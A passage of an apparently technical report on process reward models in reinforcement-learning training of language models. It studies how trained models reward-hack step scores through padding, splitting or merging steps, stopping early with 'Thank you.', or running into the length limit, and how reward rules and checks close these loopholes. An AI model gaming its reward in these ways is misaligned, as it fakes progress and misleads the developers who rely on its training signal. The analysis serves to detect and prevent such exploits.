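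Wei and colleagues multiply the quality score by a factor that favours responses shorter than the group's average. A response one standard deviation longer than average loses about 5%, roughly what the split in the example would gain. In their experiments on three models, responses became 32% to 53% shorter on average, and accuracy rose by 4 to 14 percentage points. Padding clearly didn't dominate, but the length factor may be enough to explain that. They tested different strengths of this factor but did not vary the step boundaries.

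Fixed chunks have a drawback for ordinary PRMs, which learn from complete steps. A cut after 50 tokens can fall in the middle of an equation, where there may be nothing to judge yet. Entropy doesn't have this problem because it can be calculated at every token.

Some methods place step boundaries at high-entropy tokens, where the model is unsure how to continue, on the theory that it makes decisions there. *Rectifying LLM Thought from Lens of Optimization* (2025) ranks segments by the entropy of their first token and calculates the process reward from only the top k. The stated aims are to save computation and make the reward more effective, but a fixed k also limits what a model can gain by splitting, because extra segments don't increase the number that are scored. This protection is incomplete. Although the model can't move a boundary by typing a blank line, the entropy comes from the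 model being trained, and training can change where it is uncertain.

*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) lets the evaluator redraw the boundaries after it has judged the steps. In a correct solution, it merges neighbouring steps with the same verdict into one "thought", and each thought gets a single reward. When the final answer is wrong, as in the five-step solution at the start of this section, the method groups steps by whether they match the answer, but the principle is the same. Three correct steps, one wrong step and one correct step become three thoughts, and there are still three if the model splits every correct step into four.

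The paper lists resistance to reward hacking among the advantages of this design. By construction, the model can't gain from repeated positive verdicts, but the design is less secure if the model alternates between correct and wrong steps. Inserting a wrong step in the middle of a correct passage turns one correct thought into two, with a wrong one between them. If the method sums rewards of +1 and −1, the total doesn't change. If the reward for a correct thought is larger than the penalty for a wrong one, the model gains by making a mistake and then recovering.

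One could test external boundaries directly by training the same model twice with the same scorer, once with the model's own tags and once with fixed boundaries, and comparing step counts and accuracy. Wei and colleagues compare complete training methods instead, so their results can't isolate the effect of the boundaries. The argument for taking boundaries out of the model's control is mostly arithmetic so far, but the arithmetic is simple, and the exploits that fixed boundaries would prevent did occur in training.

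## When does it pay to stop early or to be cut off?

Fixed step boundaries prevent a model from controlling where its steps end, but it still controls where the response ends. It gains by stopping before it has solved the problem whenever the reward it keeps by stopping is larger than the expected reward from continuing.

### Stopping at a high score

Potential-based shaping requires the potential to be zero at the end of a response. If a designer uses a PRM's latest score as the potential and doesn't set it to zero at the end, then with γ = 1 the return is the outcome reward plus the last score, minus Φ(s₀), which is the same for all responses.

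The model has written half a solution, and the PRM scores it 0.9. If the model finishes, it gets the right answer 30% of the time. The PRM then gives the finished solution 0.95 if the answer is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. With an outcome reward of 1 for a right answer, finishing is worth

0.3 × (1 + 0.95) + 0.7 × (0 + 0.1) = 0.655

while stopping immediately is worth 0.9.

| | Finish | Stop now |
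|---|---|---|
| The response keeps its last score | 0.655 | 0.9 |
| Zero terminal potential | 0.3 | 0 |

The model has an incentive to stop because the PRM is overconfident. Finishing the solution would lower the expected score by 0.545, to 0.355, and add only 0.3 in expected outcome reward. If the PRM's scores were accurate, the current score would equal the average of the scores that could follow it, and finishing would never be worse than stopping.

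A larger outcome reward discourages stopping early on problems that the model can often solve, but the incentive to stop is strongest on the hardest problems. In this example, a weight of 2 is enough to make finishing better than stopping (0.955 against 0.9). If the model would get the right answer only 5% of the time, the weight would have to be above 15.

In Cheng and colleagues' example of a response about rotating a complex number, the PRM's score fell from 0.99 at the end of the plan to −0.32 at the end of the solution. A model rewarded by its last score would therefore have scored higher by stopping after the plan.

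### When another step can only lose reward

To prevent padding, a designer might allow only step rewards of zero or less, such as 0 for a sound step and −1 for a wrong one. Filler then earns nothing, but every further step risks a penalty. If a solution needs ten more steps and the PRM marks each one wrong 5% of the time, continuing lowers the total reward by 0.5 on average. With an outcome reward of 1, the model gains by finishing only if its chance of a right answer is above 50%. A flat penalty per step also encourages stopping, but it is the same for careful and careless models, whereas penalties for mistakes give weaker models more reason to stop.

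*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which doing nothing is sometimes the best policy. An agent on a grid loses 1 point for each move and nothing for standing still. Two corners are goals worth 50 and 20 points, and an episode lasts at most three time steps. An agent that knew how much time was left learned to walk to the nearest goal if it could reach it in time and to stay put otherwise. A language model that can't yet solve a problem can similarly avoid every penalty by giving an empty response. The agent loses nothing by standing still when the goal is out of reach, but the language model gives up attempts from which it might have learned to solve the problem.

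Some rules for combining scores favour short responses even when no score is negative. If the reward is the product of step scores between 0 and 1, an extra step can lower the reward but never raise it. Five steps that score 0.95 each give a reward of 0.77, while twenty give 0.36. The logarithm of the product is a sum of terms that are all zero or less, so this rule carries the same risk of rewarding early stopping as penalties for mistakes do.

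If the reward is the lowest step score, an extra step can't raise it, and lowers it only by scoring below all the others. This rule therefore penalises length less than multiplying the scores does. If scores are independent and uniformly distributed between 0.8 and 1, the expected reward is 0.90 for one step, 0.83 for five and 0.81 for twenty.

PURE only approximates the minimum step score. It uses a weighted average in which a step with score r has a weight proportional to e^(−r/0.1), so low scores dominate, but extra steps can still raise the average. A response whose only step scores 0.6 would get 0.61 after one more step at 0.95, and 0.73 after twenty. If the original step scored −0.5 instead, the same twenty steps would add almost nothing. Padding can therefore slightly raise the score of a response whose steps all score fairly well, but it adds almost nothing when the response contains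 a clear mistake.

### Why "Thank you." can get a high score

In PURE's run trained only on PRM scores, the model stopped as early as possible from update 270 onward, writing "Thank you." or nothing. The process reward kept rising while the share of correct answers, which the researchers recorded but did not use for training, fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues write that this was the most common kind of reward hacking in runs of this type.

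They attribute it to the PRM processing text from left to right, which means its score for a step can't take account of anything that comes later. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error, and a complete solution could follow it, so its score doesn't reflect the fact that none does.

Cheng and colleagues call the failure inevitable with current PRMs of this kind. That seems right as long as the PRM scores each step as part of an unfinished response. A high score for "Thank you." could even be an accurate estimate of what might still happen, since a capable model could go on to solve the problem. The mistake is to use that estimate to judge a finished response. A scorer that also receives the end-of-sequence token could in principle distinguish finished responses from unfinished ones. Cheng and colleagues suggest PRMs that produce written assessments as a possible solution, but they did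 not test one. For problems with known answers, they used the outcome reward as a remedy, since an empty response does not earn it.

### Running into the length limit

A response cut off at the length limit has no end-of-sequence token, so a program that subtracts the accumulated potential only at that token leaves the potential in the return. Grześ explicitly counts stopping after a fixed number of steps as an ending, where the potential must be zero.

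Suppose the model has reached a wrong answer that the PRM scores 0.8. If the model ends the response itself, the program subtracts the 0.8 and the outcome reward is 0. If it goes on "checking" its work until it hits the length limit, it keeps the 0.8, which is most of the reward for a right answer. If the model hasn't completed an answer, being cut off gives a higher expected reward than finishing whenever the last score is higher than the chance that the finished answer would be right. If the answer checker accepts answers from truncated responses, a right answer with the same 0.8 score gets 1.8 when the response is cut off and 1 when the model stops.

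A reward for length gives the model a more direct reason to reach the limit. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) tested a reward from earlier work that combines correctness with the response's length as a fraction of the maximum, adding the two together. Responses grew rapidly until they exceeded the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. By update 54, the limit was cutting off 52.9% of them, and performance had dropped severely. The paper's own length reward, which becomes a penalty before the response reaches the limit, kept truncation low.

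### A true end or an interruption?

*Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a widely used reinforcement-learning software library, distinguishes *termination*, where an episode ends because of the state reached, from *truncation*, where it ends because of time. If a car race terminates after a set number of laps, the agent should drive as well as possible over exactly those laps, but if a time limit merely interrupts the race, the agent should drive as though it would continue.

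The distinction changes the *target*, the number towards which training moves a state's estimated value. After a true end, the target is the last reward, r. After an interruption, Pardo and colleagues add the discounted estimated value of the state where the episode stopped, which gives r + γv(s′). For example, a truncated response might have a last reward of 0 and an estimated value of 0.7, with γ = 1. The target is then 0 if the cut-off counts as a true end and 0.7 if it counts as an interruption.

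In their experiments, a simulated hopping robot behaved quite differently depending on whether the time limit counted as a true end or an interruption. When the limit was a true end and the robot knew how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward at the last moment to gain distance, though it would have fallen if the episode had continued. When the limit counted as an interruption, episodes of only 200 time steps were enough for the robot to learn to hop for at least a million.

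For a language model, the right value for a cut-off response depends on why there is a limit. If users will face the same limit, a response cut off before its answer has failed, and a value of 0 is correct. If the limit exists only to save computing time during training, 0 is too low for long reasoning that would have succeeded with more room.

But treating the cut-off as an interruption has a drawback for text. Adding an estimated value of 0.7 to the return at the limit has the same effect as leaving a terminal potential of 0.7. An estimate that is too high therefore rewards the model for being cut off. With the hopping robot, such an error can be corrected, because the robot can reach a similar position early in another episode and continue from there. A text that reaches the maximum length is always cut off, so the training data never show how it would have ended. Letting some responses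 run past the usual limit would provide data for correcting the estimate.

### Should training penalise overlong responses or ignore them?

GRPO and similar methods compare whole responses and don't estimate the value of a state, so they usually either give a truncated response a low reward or leave it out of the update, which is called *overlong filtering* or *masking*.

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe based on GRPO, tried both. Its argument for filtering is that a penalty can punish sound reasoning merely for being long. The recipe also includes a gradual penalty, which is zero up to 16,384 tokens and then grows steadily to −1 at the limit of 20,480 tokens. Since a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, the total rewards are:

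| Response | Outcome reward | Length penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 16,384 tokens or fewer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, 18,432 tokens | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, 16,384 tokens or fewer | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cut off without an answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |

This penalty creates a mild incentive to stop early. A model that has no answer after 16,384 tokens gets −1 if it guesses wrong and −2 if the limit cuts it off. Suppose it will either find the right answer at 18,432 tokens or run into the limit. Continuing then has a higher expected reward than a wrong guess only if the chance of success is above 40%. A plain reward of −1 for truncation wouldn't create this incentive, because a wrong guess would also earn −1.

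The recipe's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 36% with filtering, and later from 38% to 41% with the gradual penalty. The researchers added their changes one after another, so these figures don't show which of the two changes would work better alone.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared filtering with a negative reward at four successive length limits, training a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems. (Here 8K means roughly 8,000 tokens.)

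| Length limit | Result of filtering compared with penalising |
|---|---|
| 8K | Clearly better |
| 16K | Slightly better |
| 24K | About the same |
| 32K | Worse |

At the 8K limit, about 30% of responses were too long at the start of training, and penalising all of them added a lot of noise. At 32K, the model trained with penalties was more concise than the one trained with filtering and scored higher on all four benchmarks, including AIME 2024 (71.4% against 70.2%). The paper estimates a standard deviation of 0.7 points for AIME 2024 scores, so that gap could be chance, but the penalised model also scored higher on all four benchmarks when both models could write up to 64K tokens.

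*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found a similar pattern. Filtering out cut-off responses helped substantially at a limit of 8K tokens but little at 20K, where the filter mostly removed unproductive responses that would have taught the model little. Together, the two papers suggest that why a response was cut off matters more than the fact that it was. A tight limit interrupts many sound solutions, while a generous one mostly catches unproductive responses, and penalising those gives the model useful information.

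Filtering can also reward length. Suppose 4 of 16 responses in a group are right. Under GRPO, with rewards of 1 and 0, the right ones have an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. A filtered response contributes nothing, as if its advantage were 0, so hitting the length limit is better than finishing with a wrong answer. Hitting the limit has a higher expected advantage than finishing whenever the model's chance of being right is below the group's average.

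Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) report results consistent with this in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*. When they trained models to write code, masking more of the truncated responses made length grow faster and settle closer to the limit, though masking 30% sped up growth about as much as masking all of them. With complete masking, performance rose quickly and then dropped quickly. *Part I* likewise found that filtering led to longer responses at a 20K limit. At an 8K limit it led to shorter ones, which the incentive to avoid a penalty doesn't explain.

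Li and colleagues address this by masking only a random share of the truncated responses, excluding any that have given a wrong answer or end in repetition. This was more stable than masking all truncated responses or none. Their repetition test checks whether the last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them. If it compares them token by token, it catches only loops whose length divides evenly into 128, so it would miss a 50-token loop.

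Results for agents also conflict. DeepSWE, an earlier project, recommended masking every attempt that runs out of context, time or turns, because this had made its training more stable. *SWE-Master* (2026), a paper on agents that fix software, tested this recommendation. With masking, the reward fell continuously until training collapsed, whereas the paper's own reward design produced steady improvement and longer attempts. Agents on hard tasks often run out of turns, so masking may have hidden many of the failures that training needed to discourage, but the paper's comparison doesn't establish this.

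A simpler rule gives a reward of 1 to correct answers within a length threshold and 0 to everything else. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses this rule because earlier work found that it could match the best trade-offs between accuracy and length. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so the model gains nothing by giving up early. Correct answers within the threshold all earn the same reward, regardless of length.

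An ordinary length limit has much the same effect without any special rule, because the model gets no reward for an answer it never reached. In *PAEC* (2026), which used a limit below 8,192 tokens, about a tenth of responses were too long at first, and the share fell as the model adapted. This pressure can help later training even if accuracy drops at first. In AceReason-Nemotron 1.1's 8K stage, the average response shrank from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48.4% to 44.6%. After further training at 16K, that model reached 56.7%, while one that had skipped the 8K stage levelled off at 51.8%.

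### Right answers that never end

A length limit protects training less well when a response can count as right without ending properly, as happened in the PURE run with doubled process rewards, which collapsed at update 365. Before update 360, wrong responses were longer and more repetitive than right ones, but this did no visible harm, presumably because training was making wrong responses less probable anyway.

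Some of the accepted responses had also begun to reach the length limit. A correct response can still be cut off if it states the answer and then keeps writing. Length, truncation and repetition kept rising until about update 380 in both right and wrong responses. Repeating good steps can slightly raise PURE's approximate minimum, which may have added to the problem, but Cheng and colleagues did not examine this.

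A rule based on how the response ends would be harder to evade than the repetition detector this model evaded, because a response either contains the end-of-sequence token or doesn't. DAPO's penalty partly serves as such a rule, since it gradually lowers the reward for a right answer from 1 to 0 at the length limit.

*Ring-Zero* (2026), a paper on training a trillion-parameter model, compared two format rewards. When the reward only checked for a tag, responses rapidly became longer while the reward stayed flat. The added length was useless text at the end of responses, and a stricter format reward that required the end-of-sequence token prevented it.

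Requiring a proper ending doesn't stop responses from getting longer. *Ring-Zero* found that responses kept growing even on easy questions that the model had answered correctly on its first attempt. Doubling the length limit from 16K to 32K nearly doubled the average length but raised the reward only slightly. The paper attributes this growth to a training objective that gives every token equal weight, so longer responses count for more.

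## Which changes to the reward close which loophole?

The rule for combining step scores determines which exploits increase the reward, so changing the rule can close some loopholes without improving the scorer. The table below applies seven rules to the three responses from the padding example. Each response has five solution steps that score 0.95, and B and C add 40 filler steps that score 0.15. The outcome reward again has a weight of 5, and γ = 1. For the potential differences, the potential is the PRM's latest score, and the prompt's potential is zero. The figures were calculated for this report from the rules' definitions and are not results from any paper.

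| Rule | A: right | B: wrong, padded | C: right, padded | Does padding pay? | Does splitting pay? | Does merging pay? | Does stopping early pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9.75 | 10.75 | 15.75 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mean | 5.95 | 0.24 | 5.24 | If filler scores above the mean | For good steps | For bad steps | Before weak steps |
| Minimum | 5.95 | 0.15 | 5.15 | No | No | If the scorer misses errors in long steps | Yes |
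| Clip, threshold 0.5 | 5.00 | −14.00 | −9.00 | No | No | For bad steps | Yes |
| Delta | 5.95 | 0.95 | 5.95 | Not in total, but see below | If it gives a better first step | No | No |
| Potential difference, last score kept | 5.95 | 0.15 | 5.15 | If the last line scores high | If the last line scores high | If the merged last step scores higher | At a high score |
| Potential difference, zero at the end | 5.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 | No | No | No | No |

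Only the sum ranks B, the padded wrong answer, above A, the short right one. Every other rule puts A at least 5 points ahead, so all of them fix the original example. They differ more when the filler scores well. If C ended with 40 copies of a closing sentence that scores 0.98, both the mean and the last score would rise to about 0.98, and C would beat A under those two rules. The minimum, Clip, Delta and zero terminal potential would give A and C equal returns, so they would neither reward nor discourage the padding.

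Using only the last score as the reward is risky because a short added ending can raise it. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) searched for 100-token strings that would raise a PRM's last score when appended to flawed solutions. The average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95 with a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, but only from 0.29 to 0.35 at best with a 7-billion-parameter version.

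The last row closes all four loopholes, provided the program also subtracts the potential from truncated responses. Its three returns each equal the outcome reward. Real systems often only approximate this row. *TACO* (2026), a method for agents that use tools, probes the model for an answer after its first stretch of reasoning and again after a tool call. It rewards the change in correctness, Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and cites the theorem with zero terminal potential. The paper calls this a soundness argument, not an end-to-end guarantee, because the method normalises rewards within a group and the probe only approximates the value of a state.

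A simpler gap also arises because the model has already written something by state s₁. Φ(s₁) can therefore vary between responses, and the difference alone doesn't subtract Φ(s₂) at the end. A response that is wrong before the tool call and right after it gets 1 from this part of the reward, while one that was right all along gets 0.

### Clip: no reward for a good step

Gao and colleagues proposed Clip and Delta after their run with raw PRM scores had collapsed. Clip replaces each step's score with

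min(score − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. With η = 0.5, any step that scores 0.5 or more gets 0, and a filler step that scores 0.15 gets −0.35. Since no step can earn a positive reward, the model can't gain by adding one. In their tests on artificially padded solutions, the return under Clip fell further as the repetition grew longer.

The threshold η determines which steps Clip penalises. At η = 0.1, the emoji and single words in the paper's example response, which scored between 0.12 and 0.20, would get 0. At 0.5 they are penalised heavily, but the empty headings that scored above 0.93 still get 0, the same as a sound step. A much higher threshold would also penalise sound steps whenever the PRM is unsure about them.

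Clip adds its penalties together, so the total grows with the number of low-scoring steps. Fifteen filler steps add a penalty of 5.25, which puts a right answer below a wrong one whose steps all look sound. A model can also gain by merging wrong steps. Two that score 0.1 each have a total penalty of 0.8, but if the merged step also scores 0.1, the penalty is only 0.4.

Clip is also one of the rewards under which an extra step can lower the total step reward but never raise it, which favours stopping early. A large outcome reward limits this. Suppose ten steps remain and each has a 5% chance of scoring 0.1, which brings a penalty of 0.4. The expected penalty is 10 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.2, so with a weight of 5 on the outcome, finishing raises the expected reward if the chance of a right answer is above 4%. Problems without known answers have no outcome reward to offset the penalties, so an empty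 response gets the highest possible reward, 0.

### Delta: each step's score minus the next step's

Delta gives each step its own score minus the score of the step that follows. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step gets nothing because the outcome reward already covers it. For a response whose four steps score 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, the rewards are:

| Step | PRM score | Delta reward | Return-to-go, without the outcome |
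|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

Step 2 gets a negative reward because step 3 has a higher score. But the later scores cancel when the rewards are added up, so the return-to-go of every step except the last equals its own score. Gao and colleagues prove that, in general, a non-final step has a return-to-go of α times its own score plus the outcome reward, where α is the weight on step rewards (1 in their experiments). Since no score exceeds 1, the step rewards can never add more than α, however long the response is.

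Delta resembles potential-based shaping with the sign reversed. Potential-based shaping rewards a step for how much its score exceeds the previous step's, whereas Delta rewards it for how much its score exceeds the next step's. Delta fits the shaping formula only if the potential is minus the score of the step being written. This potential depends on the action as well as the state, so it leaves a −Φ(s, a) term, which here is the step's score. Applying the correction in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* would mean subtracting the PRM's score again. Gao and colleagues leave the score in, so the reward is bounded but not policy-invariant.

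The whole response earns its first step's score plus the outcome reward. With a weight of 5 on the outcome, raising the first step's score from 0.60 to 0.98 adds as much reward as a 7.6-percentage-point gain in accuracy. A response with only one step earns no step reward, so putting a safe opening line in its own step can raise the total by up to 1, equivalent to a 20-point gain in accuracy. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly notes that bonuses an agent can collect only once can't accumulate but can still change which course of action scores highest.

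### Does Delta still favour one more step?

Suppose a model has worked out the right answer, and its latest step scored 0.95. It can write a closing line and stop, or first write an unnecessary step that scores 0.90.

| | Close and end | Extra step, then close and end |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the latest step | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Reward for the extra step | – | 0.90 |
| Reward for the closing line | 0 | 0 |
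| Outcome reward | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 5.95 | 5.95 |
| Return-to-go from the choice onward | 5.00 | 5.90 |

The totals are equal because the extra step earns 0.90 and lowers the previous step's reward by the same amount. But an algorithm that uses the return-to-go ignores that loss, since it leaves out earlier rewards because an action normally can't change them. Under Delta, each step's reward depends on the next step, so the next action does change it. The update therefore favours the extra step by the full 0.90 over ending. Filler that scores 0.15 has a smaller advantage, 5.15 against 5.00.

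(The policy-gradient formula that Gao and colleagues print after their proof gives the last step its own score too, which contradicts the proof. Under that version, the extra step would have the advantage only if it scored higher than the closing line.)

A potential difference with zero terminal potential doesn't favour the extra step. From the same point, closing immediately and adding the step both give a return-to-go of 5 − 0.95 = 4.05. The loophole comes from combining Delta with the return-to-go, so Delta wouldn't favour the extra step either if training used each response's total return for all of its tokens, as GRPO commonly does.

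Still, Gao and colleagues report stable training over five epochs with Delta, using PPO and the return-to-go. This may be because Delta limits the incentive to pad. Under the sum, if a model adds 40 steps that each score 0.90, the first has a return-to-go 36 points higher than ending there, and the gap grows with every further step. Under Delta, the gap is 0.90 whether the model adds one step or 40.

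The extra step may also be rare. If a model usually ends after stating its answer, its eight samples per question will seldom include an extra step, and training can only reinforce what the model samples. The penalty for departing from the original model further discourages adding steps. These explanations are plausible, but the paper doesn't test them. It gives no step counts for the Delta run, so responses could have slowly gained harmless extra steps while accuracy stayed stable.

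### How much did Clip and Delta help?

The table gives results for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on MATH. Greedy accuracy comes from always choosing the most probable next token, and sampled accuracy from drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Reward during training | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Outcome reward + Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
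| Outcome reward + Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Outcome reward + Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

These gains are small. On the 5,000 problems in the MATH test, using greedy decoding, Delta solves five more than the outcome reward, Clip solves 14 fewer, and the combination solves 43 more. An accuracy of about 31% on this test has a standard error of roughly 0.65 percentage points, and only one result is reported per method. Most of the improvement over the untrained model's 24.90% comes from the outcome reward. Both changes clearly prevented the collapse, but that doesn't mean they beat the outcome reward.

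Gao and colleagues also tested the combination on five other models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Across all six models, the change in greedy accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.42 points to a gain of 0.86, with an average gain of about 0.4. Sampled accuracy improved on every model, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, which is better evidence that the step scores helped. The chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts was unchanged for one model and slightly lower for another, according to the paper's own table, although Gao and colleagues claim an improvement on every measure except one model's greedy accuracy.

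### Scoring a response by its worst step

In PURE, Cheng and colleagues instead use the lowest step score to determine the reward. If step w has the lowest score, every step up to and including w gets that score as its return, and the steps after w get 0. The earlier steps get the low score because they led to the worst step, and the later ones get 0 because they couldn't have prevented it.

To avoid rewriting the training code, PURE replaces each score with its term in the weighted average described earlier, then adds up the results as usual. For a step with score rᵢ, the new reward is

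rᵢ · e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σ e^(−rⱼ/T)

where the sum covers all steps in the response and T, the *temperature*, controls how strongly the worst step dominates. As T approaches zero, the worst step gets all the weight, and the total becomes the exact minimum.

In the nine-step response about rotating a complex number, the lowest score is −0.70, at step 7. With PURE's usual temperature of 0.1, the return-to-go is about −0.66 for steps 1 to 5, −0.58 for steps 6 and 7, and −0.01 for the last two. The three planning steps, which were reinforced when the scores were summed, are now penalized for the wrong solution.

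But the same response also shows why the minimum favours stopping early. Ending after the plan would have raised the return by only 0.17 under the sum, compared with 1.45 under PURE's rule (from −0.66 to 0.79), because the plan contains no low score. PURE's rule prevents good steps from making up for bad ones, so the model gains more by stopping before the bad steps.

Tiwari and colleagues found a similar trade-off. They used the lowest step score from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM and searched for tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search failed, and the average score fell from 0.66 to 0.44. They attribute this to using the minimum, since improving one step doesn't help if another gets worse. Their explanation is reasonable, but they placed these tokens before the solution instead of after it, so the comparison with the other PRMs doesn't isolate the effect of using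 the minimum.

Using the minimum step score offered less protection when a model was trained on the scores. With the Qwen PRM, the model learned to avoid mistakes by writing very little. With a PRM whose last score determined the reward, it wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. Rewards exceeded 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters could hardly have solved many of these AIME problems anyway, but that doesn't explain the high rewards.

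### What do a few verified answers add?

PURE's main experiments compare three sources of reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The verified answers are the known answers used to assign an outcome reward of 1 or 0. The last two columns separate AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, from the other four benchmarks.

| Source of reward | Average of five benchmarks | AMC23 | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
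| None (before training) | 39.5 | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| Verified answers for all problems | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| PRM scores only | 49.3 | 60.0 | 45.4 |
| PRM scores + verified answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 | 82.5 | 46.0 |

The combined reward has the highest average, but its lead on this model comes mostly from AMC23, where it solved nine more problems than either alternative. On the other four benchmarks, it leads by about 0.6 points. The results on two other models are more convincing. The combined reward beat the better alternative by 2.0 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 2.7 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, although it did not lead on AMC23 with either model.

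The 49.3 for PRM scores alone comes from the best saved version of the model. Cheng and colleagues saved a version every 50 updates, and this run ended in reward hacking at update 270. Someone without verified answers would have seen the process reward still rising and had no obvious reason to go back to an earlier version. So even for this run, they needed verified answers to select the model, though not to train it.

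PURE's results depend on the temperature too. On Qwen2.5-7B, a temperature of 0.1 gave an average of 45.6, while 0.01 and 1.0 both gave 42.8. (The paper labels these as runs with some verified answers, but its scores for 0.1 match the PRM-only run on every benchmark, so one of the labels may be wrong.)

Verified answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, even with twice the learning rate of the PRM-only run. It isn't obvious why so few were enough. Suppose "Thank you." scores 0.9, while a full solution has a lowest step score of 0.6 and is right 80% of the time. With verified answers for a tenth of the problems, full solutions average 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.68, which is still less than 0.9. With these numbers, more than 37.5% of the problems would need verified answers for full solutions to average a higher reward than "Thank you." The gap between the two scores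 may have been much smaller in practice, or the verified answers may only have delayed the exploit, and the experiments don't show which.

Another change is to let the verified answer override the step scores, as *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) does. In its example, a calculus problem with the answer 117, a right answer earns exactly 1.0, so extra steps add nothing. A known near miss of 118 earns 0.6, and any other answer earns the process score. The design subtracts 0.3 if a wrong response repeats itself to collect partial credit and 0.5 if the final answer isn't boxed, but the reward never falls below 0. This leaves two gaps. Repetition that raised the process score from 0.2 to 0.6 would still raise the reward by 0.1 after the penalty, and the penalty can't lower a reward that is already 0.

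Another method, CAPO, gives every token the outcome reward, then penalises the tokens in steps that a language model judges wrong. This gives the model being trained no bonus for extra steps, but it can still benefit from making its errors hard to find. Pan and colleagues, who describe CAPO in their survey, recommend combining verified outcomes with a light step-level evaluator. They warn that many of the results they cite from late 2024 and early 2025 had not been peer reviewed and should count as preliminary.

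### Checks before training

A developer can find many of these loopholes before training by editing a few dozen existing responses, both right and wrong, and recalculating the reward with the outcome reward included at its real weight.

- **Pad.** Add nonsense after the solution, repeat a middle step and repeat the last sentence, using anything from one copy to several hundred. The reward shouldn't rise.
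- **Split.** Add step boundaries without changing the words, first everywhere and then only within the correct steps. The reward should stay about the same.
- **Merge.** Remove all the boundaries, then only those between wrong steps. A response that contains an error shouldn't score higher as a single block.
- **Cut short.** End the response after each step, and also try an empty response and "Thank you." None of these should score higher than the average of several attempts to finish from the same point.
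- **Truncate.** Mark the same text as cut off by the length limit. It shouldn't score higher than if the model had ended it.

Gao and colleagues' tests on padded solutions cover the first check, but they compare only total returns. Delta passes such a test even though its return-to-go still favours an extra step. If training uses the return-to-go, the padding check should also compare the value of continuing with the value of ending at the point where the original response stopped.

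A lower score in the split check doesn't always reveal an exploit. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that PRMs sometimes penalise a valid partial step because the cut falls at an awkward point, so the added boundaries should come at the ends of sentences. If the check fails, the developer can take the boundaries out of the model's control. For example, *PRPO* (2026) cuts the text at a fixed number of points where the model's uncertainty spikes, with a minimum distance between them, so extra line breaks don't add steps.

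The truncation check matters more for language models than for most agents because their training usually doesn't discount future rewards. In the navigation task of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), the potential is zero at a true end, but an episode that reaches the limit of 324 steps keeps a leftover of γ³²⁴ times its last potential. That leftover would be about 4% of the last potential with γ = 0.99, and all of it without discounting (γ = 1).

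The scorer needs testing as well. Tiwari and colleagues changed the wording and verbosity of solutions, which should not affect the score, and corrupted the reasoning or swapped in a different question, which should lower it. Both PRMs passed the style tests, with scores changing by less than 0.1 in the great majority of cases. When the question no longer matched the solution, one PRM's score typically fell by about 0.8, while the other's hardly changed. Yet models trained on either PRM found exploits, so passing the style tests is a poor guide to what happens once a model optimises the score.

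### What to watch during training

Step count and response length are more informative together than separately. If the number of steps rises while the length stays the same, the model is probably splitting steps. Fewer steps at the same length suggest that it is merging them. Padding raises both, and stopping early lowers both. None of these patterns proves an exploit, since a model that learns to check its work will also write more, but each is a reason to read some responses.

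Comparing right and wrong responses can help detect padding, as in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026). One of its rewards gave a bonus of 3 for at least three lines of reasoning, which a model could earn by adding line breaks. After training, right answers averaged 6.47 lines and wrong ones 5.51, and a larger share of the lines in right answers contained arithmetic (63% against 51%). The paper concludes that the evidence doesn't support simple line padding, though subtler exploits remain possible. This seems fair, but the comparison can't show whether the reward made responses longer. That would require line counts from the same model before training, or after training without the bonus.

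The share of responses that hit the length limit should be split the same way. In the PURE run with doubled process rewards, the warning sign was truncation among accepted responses, and it appeared only four updates before training collapsed at update 365. A person who checks the curves once a day would miss it, so an automatic rule has to pause the run. Saving checkpoints often also helps, since PURE's interval of 50 updates meant going back to update 350.

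A gap between the step reward and verified accuracy is the most direct sign of trouble, and it exposed the failure of PURE's PRM-only run. Measuring it requires problems with known answers, even if the training reward never uses those answers. The developer should also record the step reward before any normalisation, because subtracting a group's average can hide a steady rise.

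## What is a step reward that cannot be farmed still good for?

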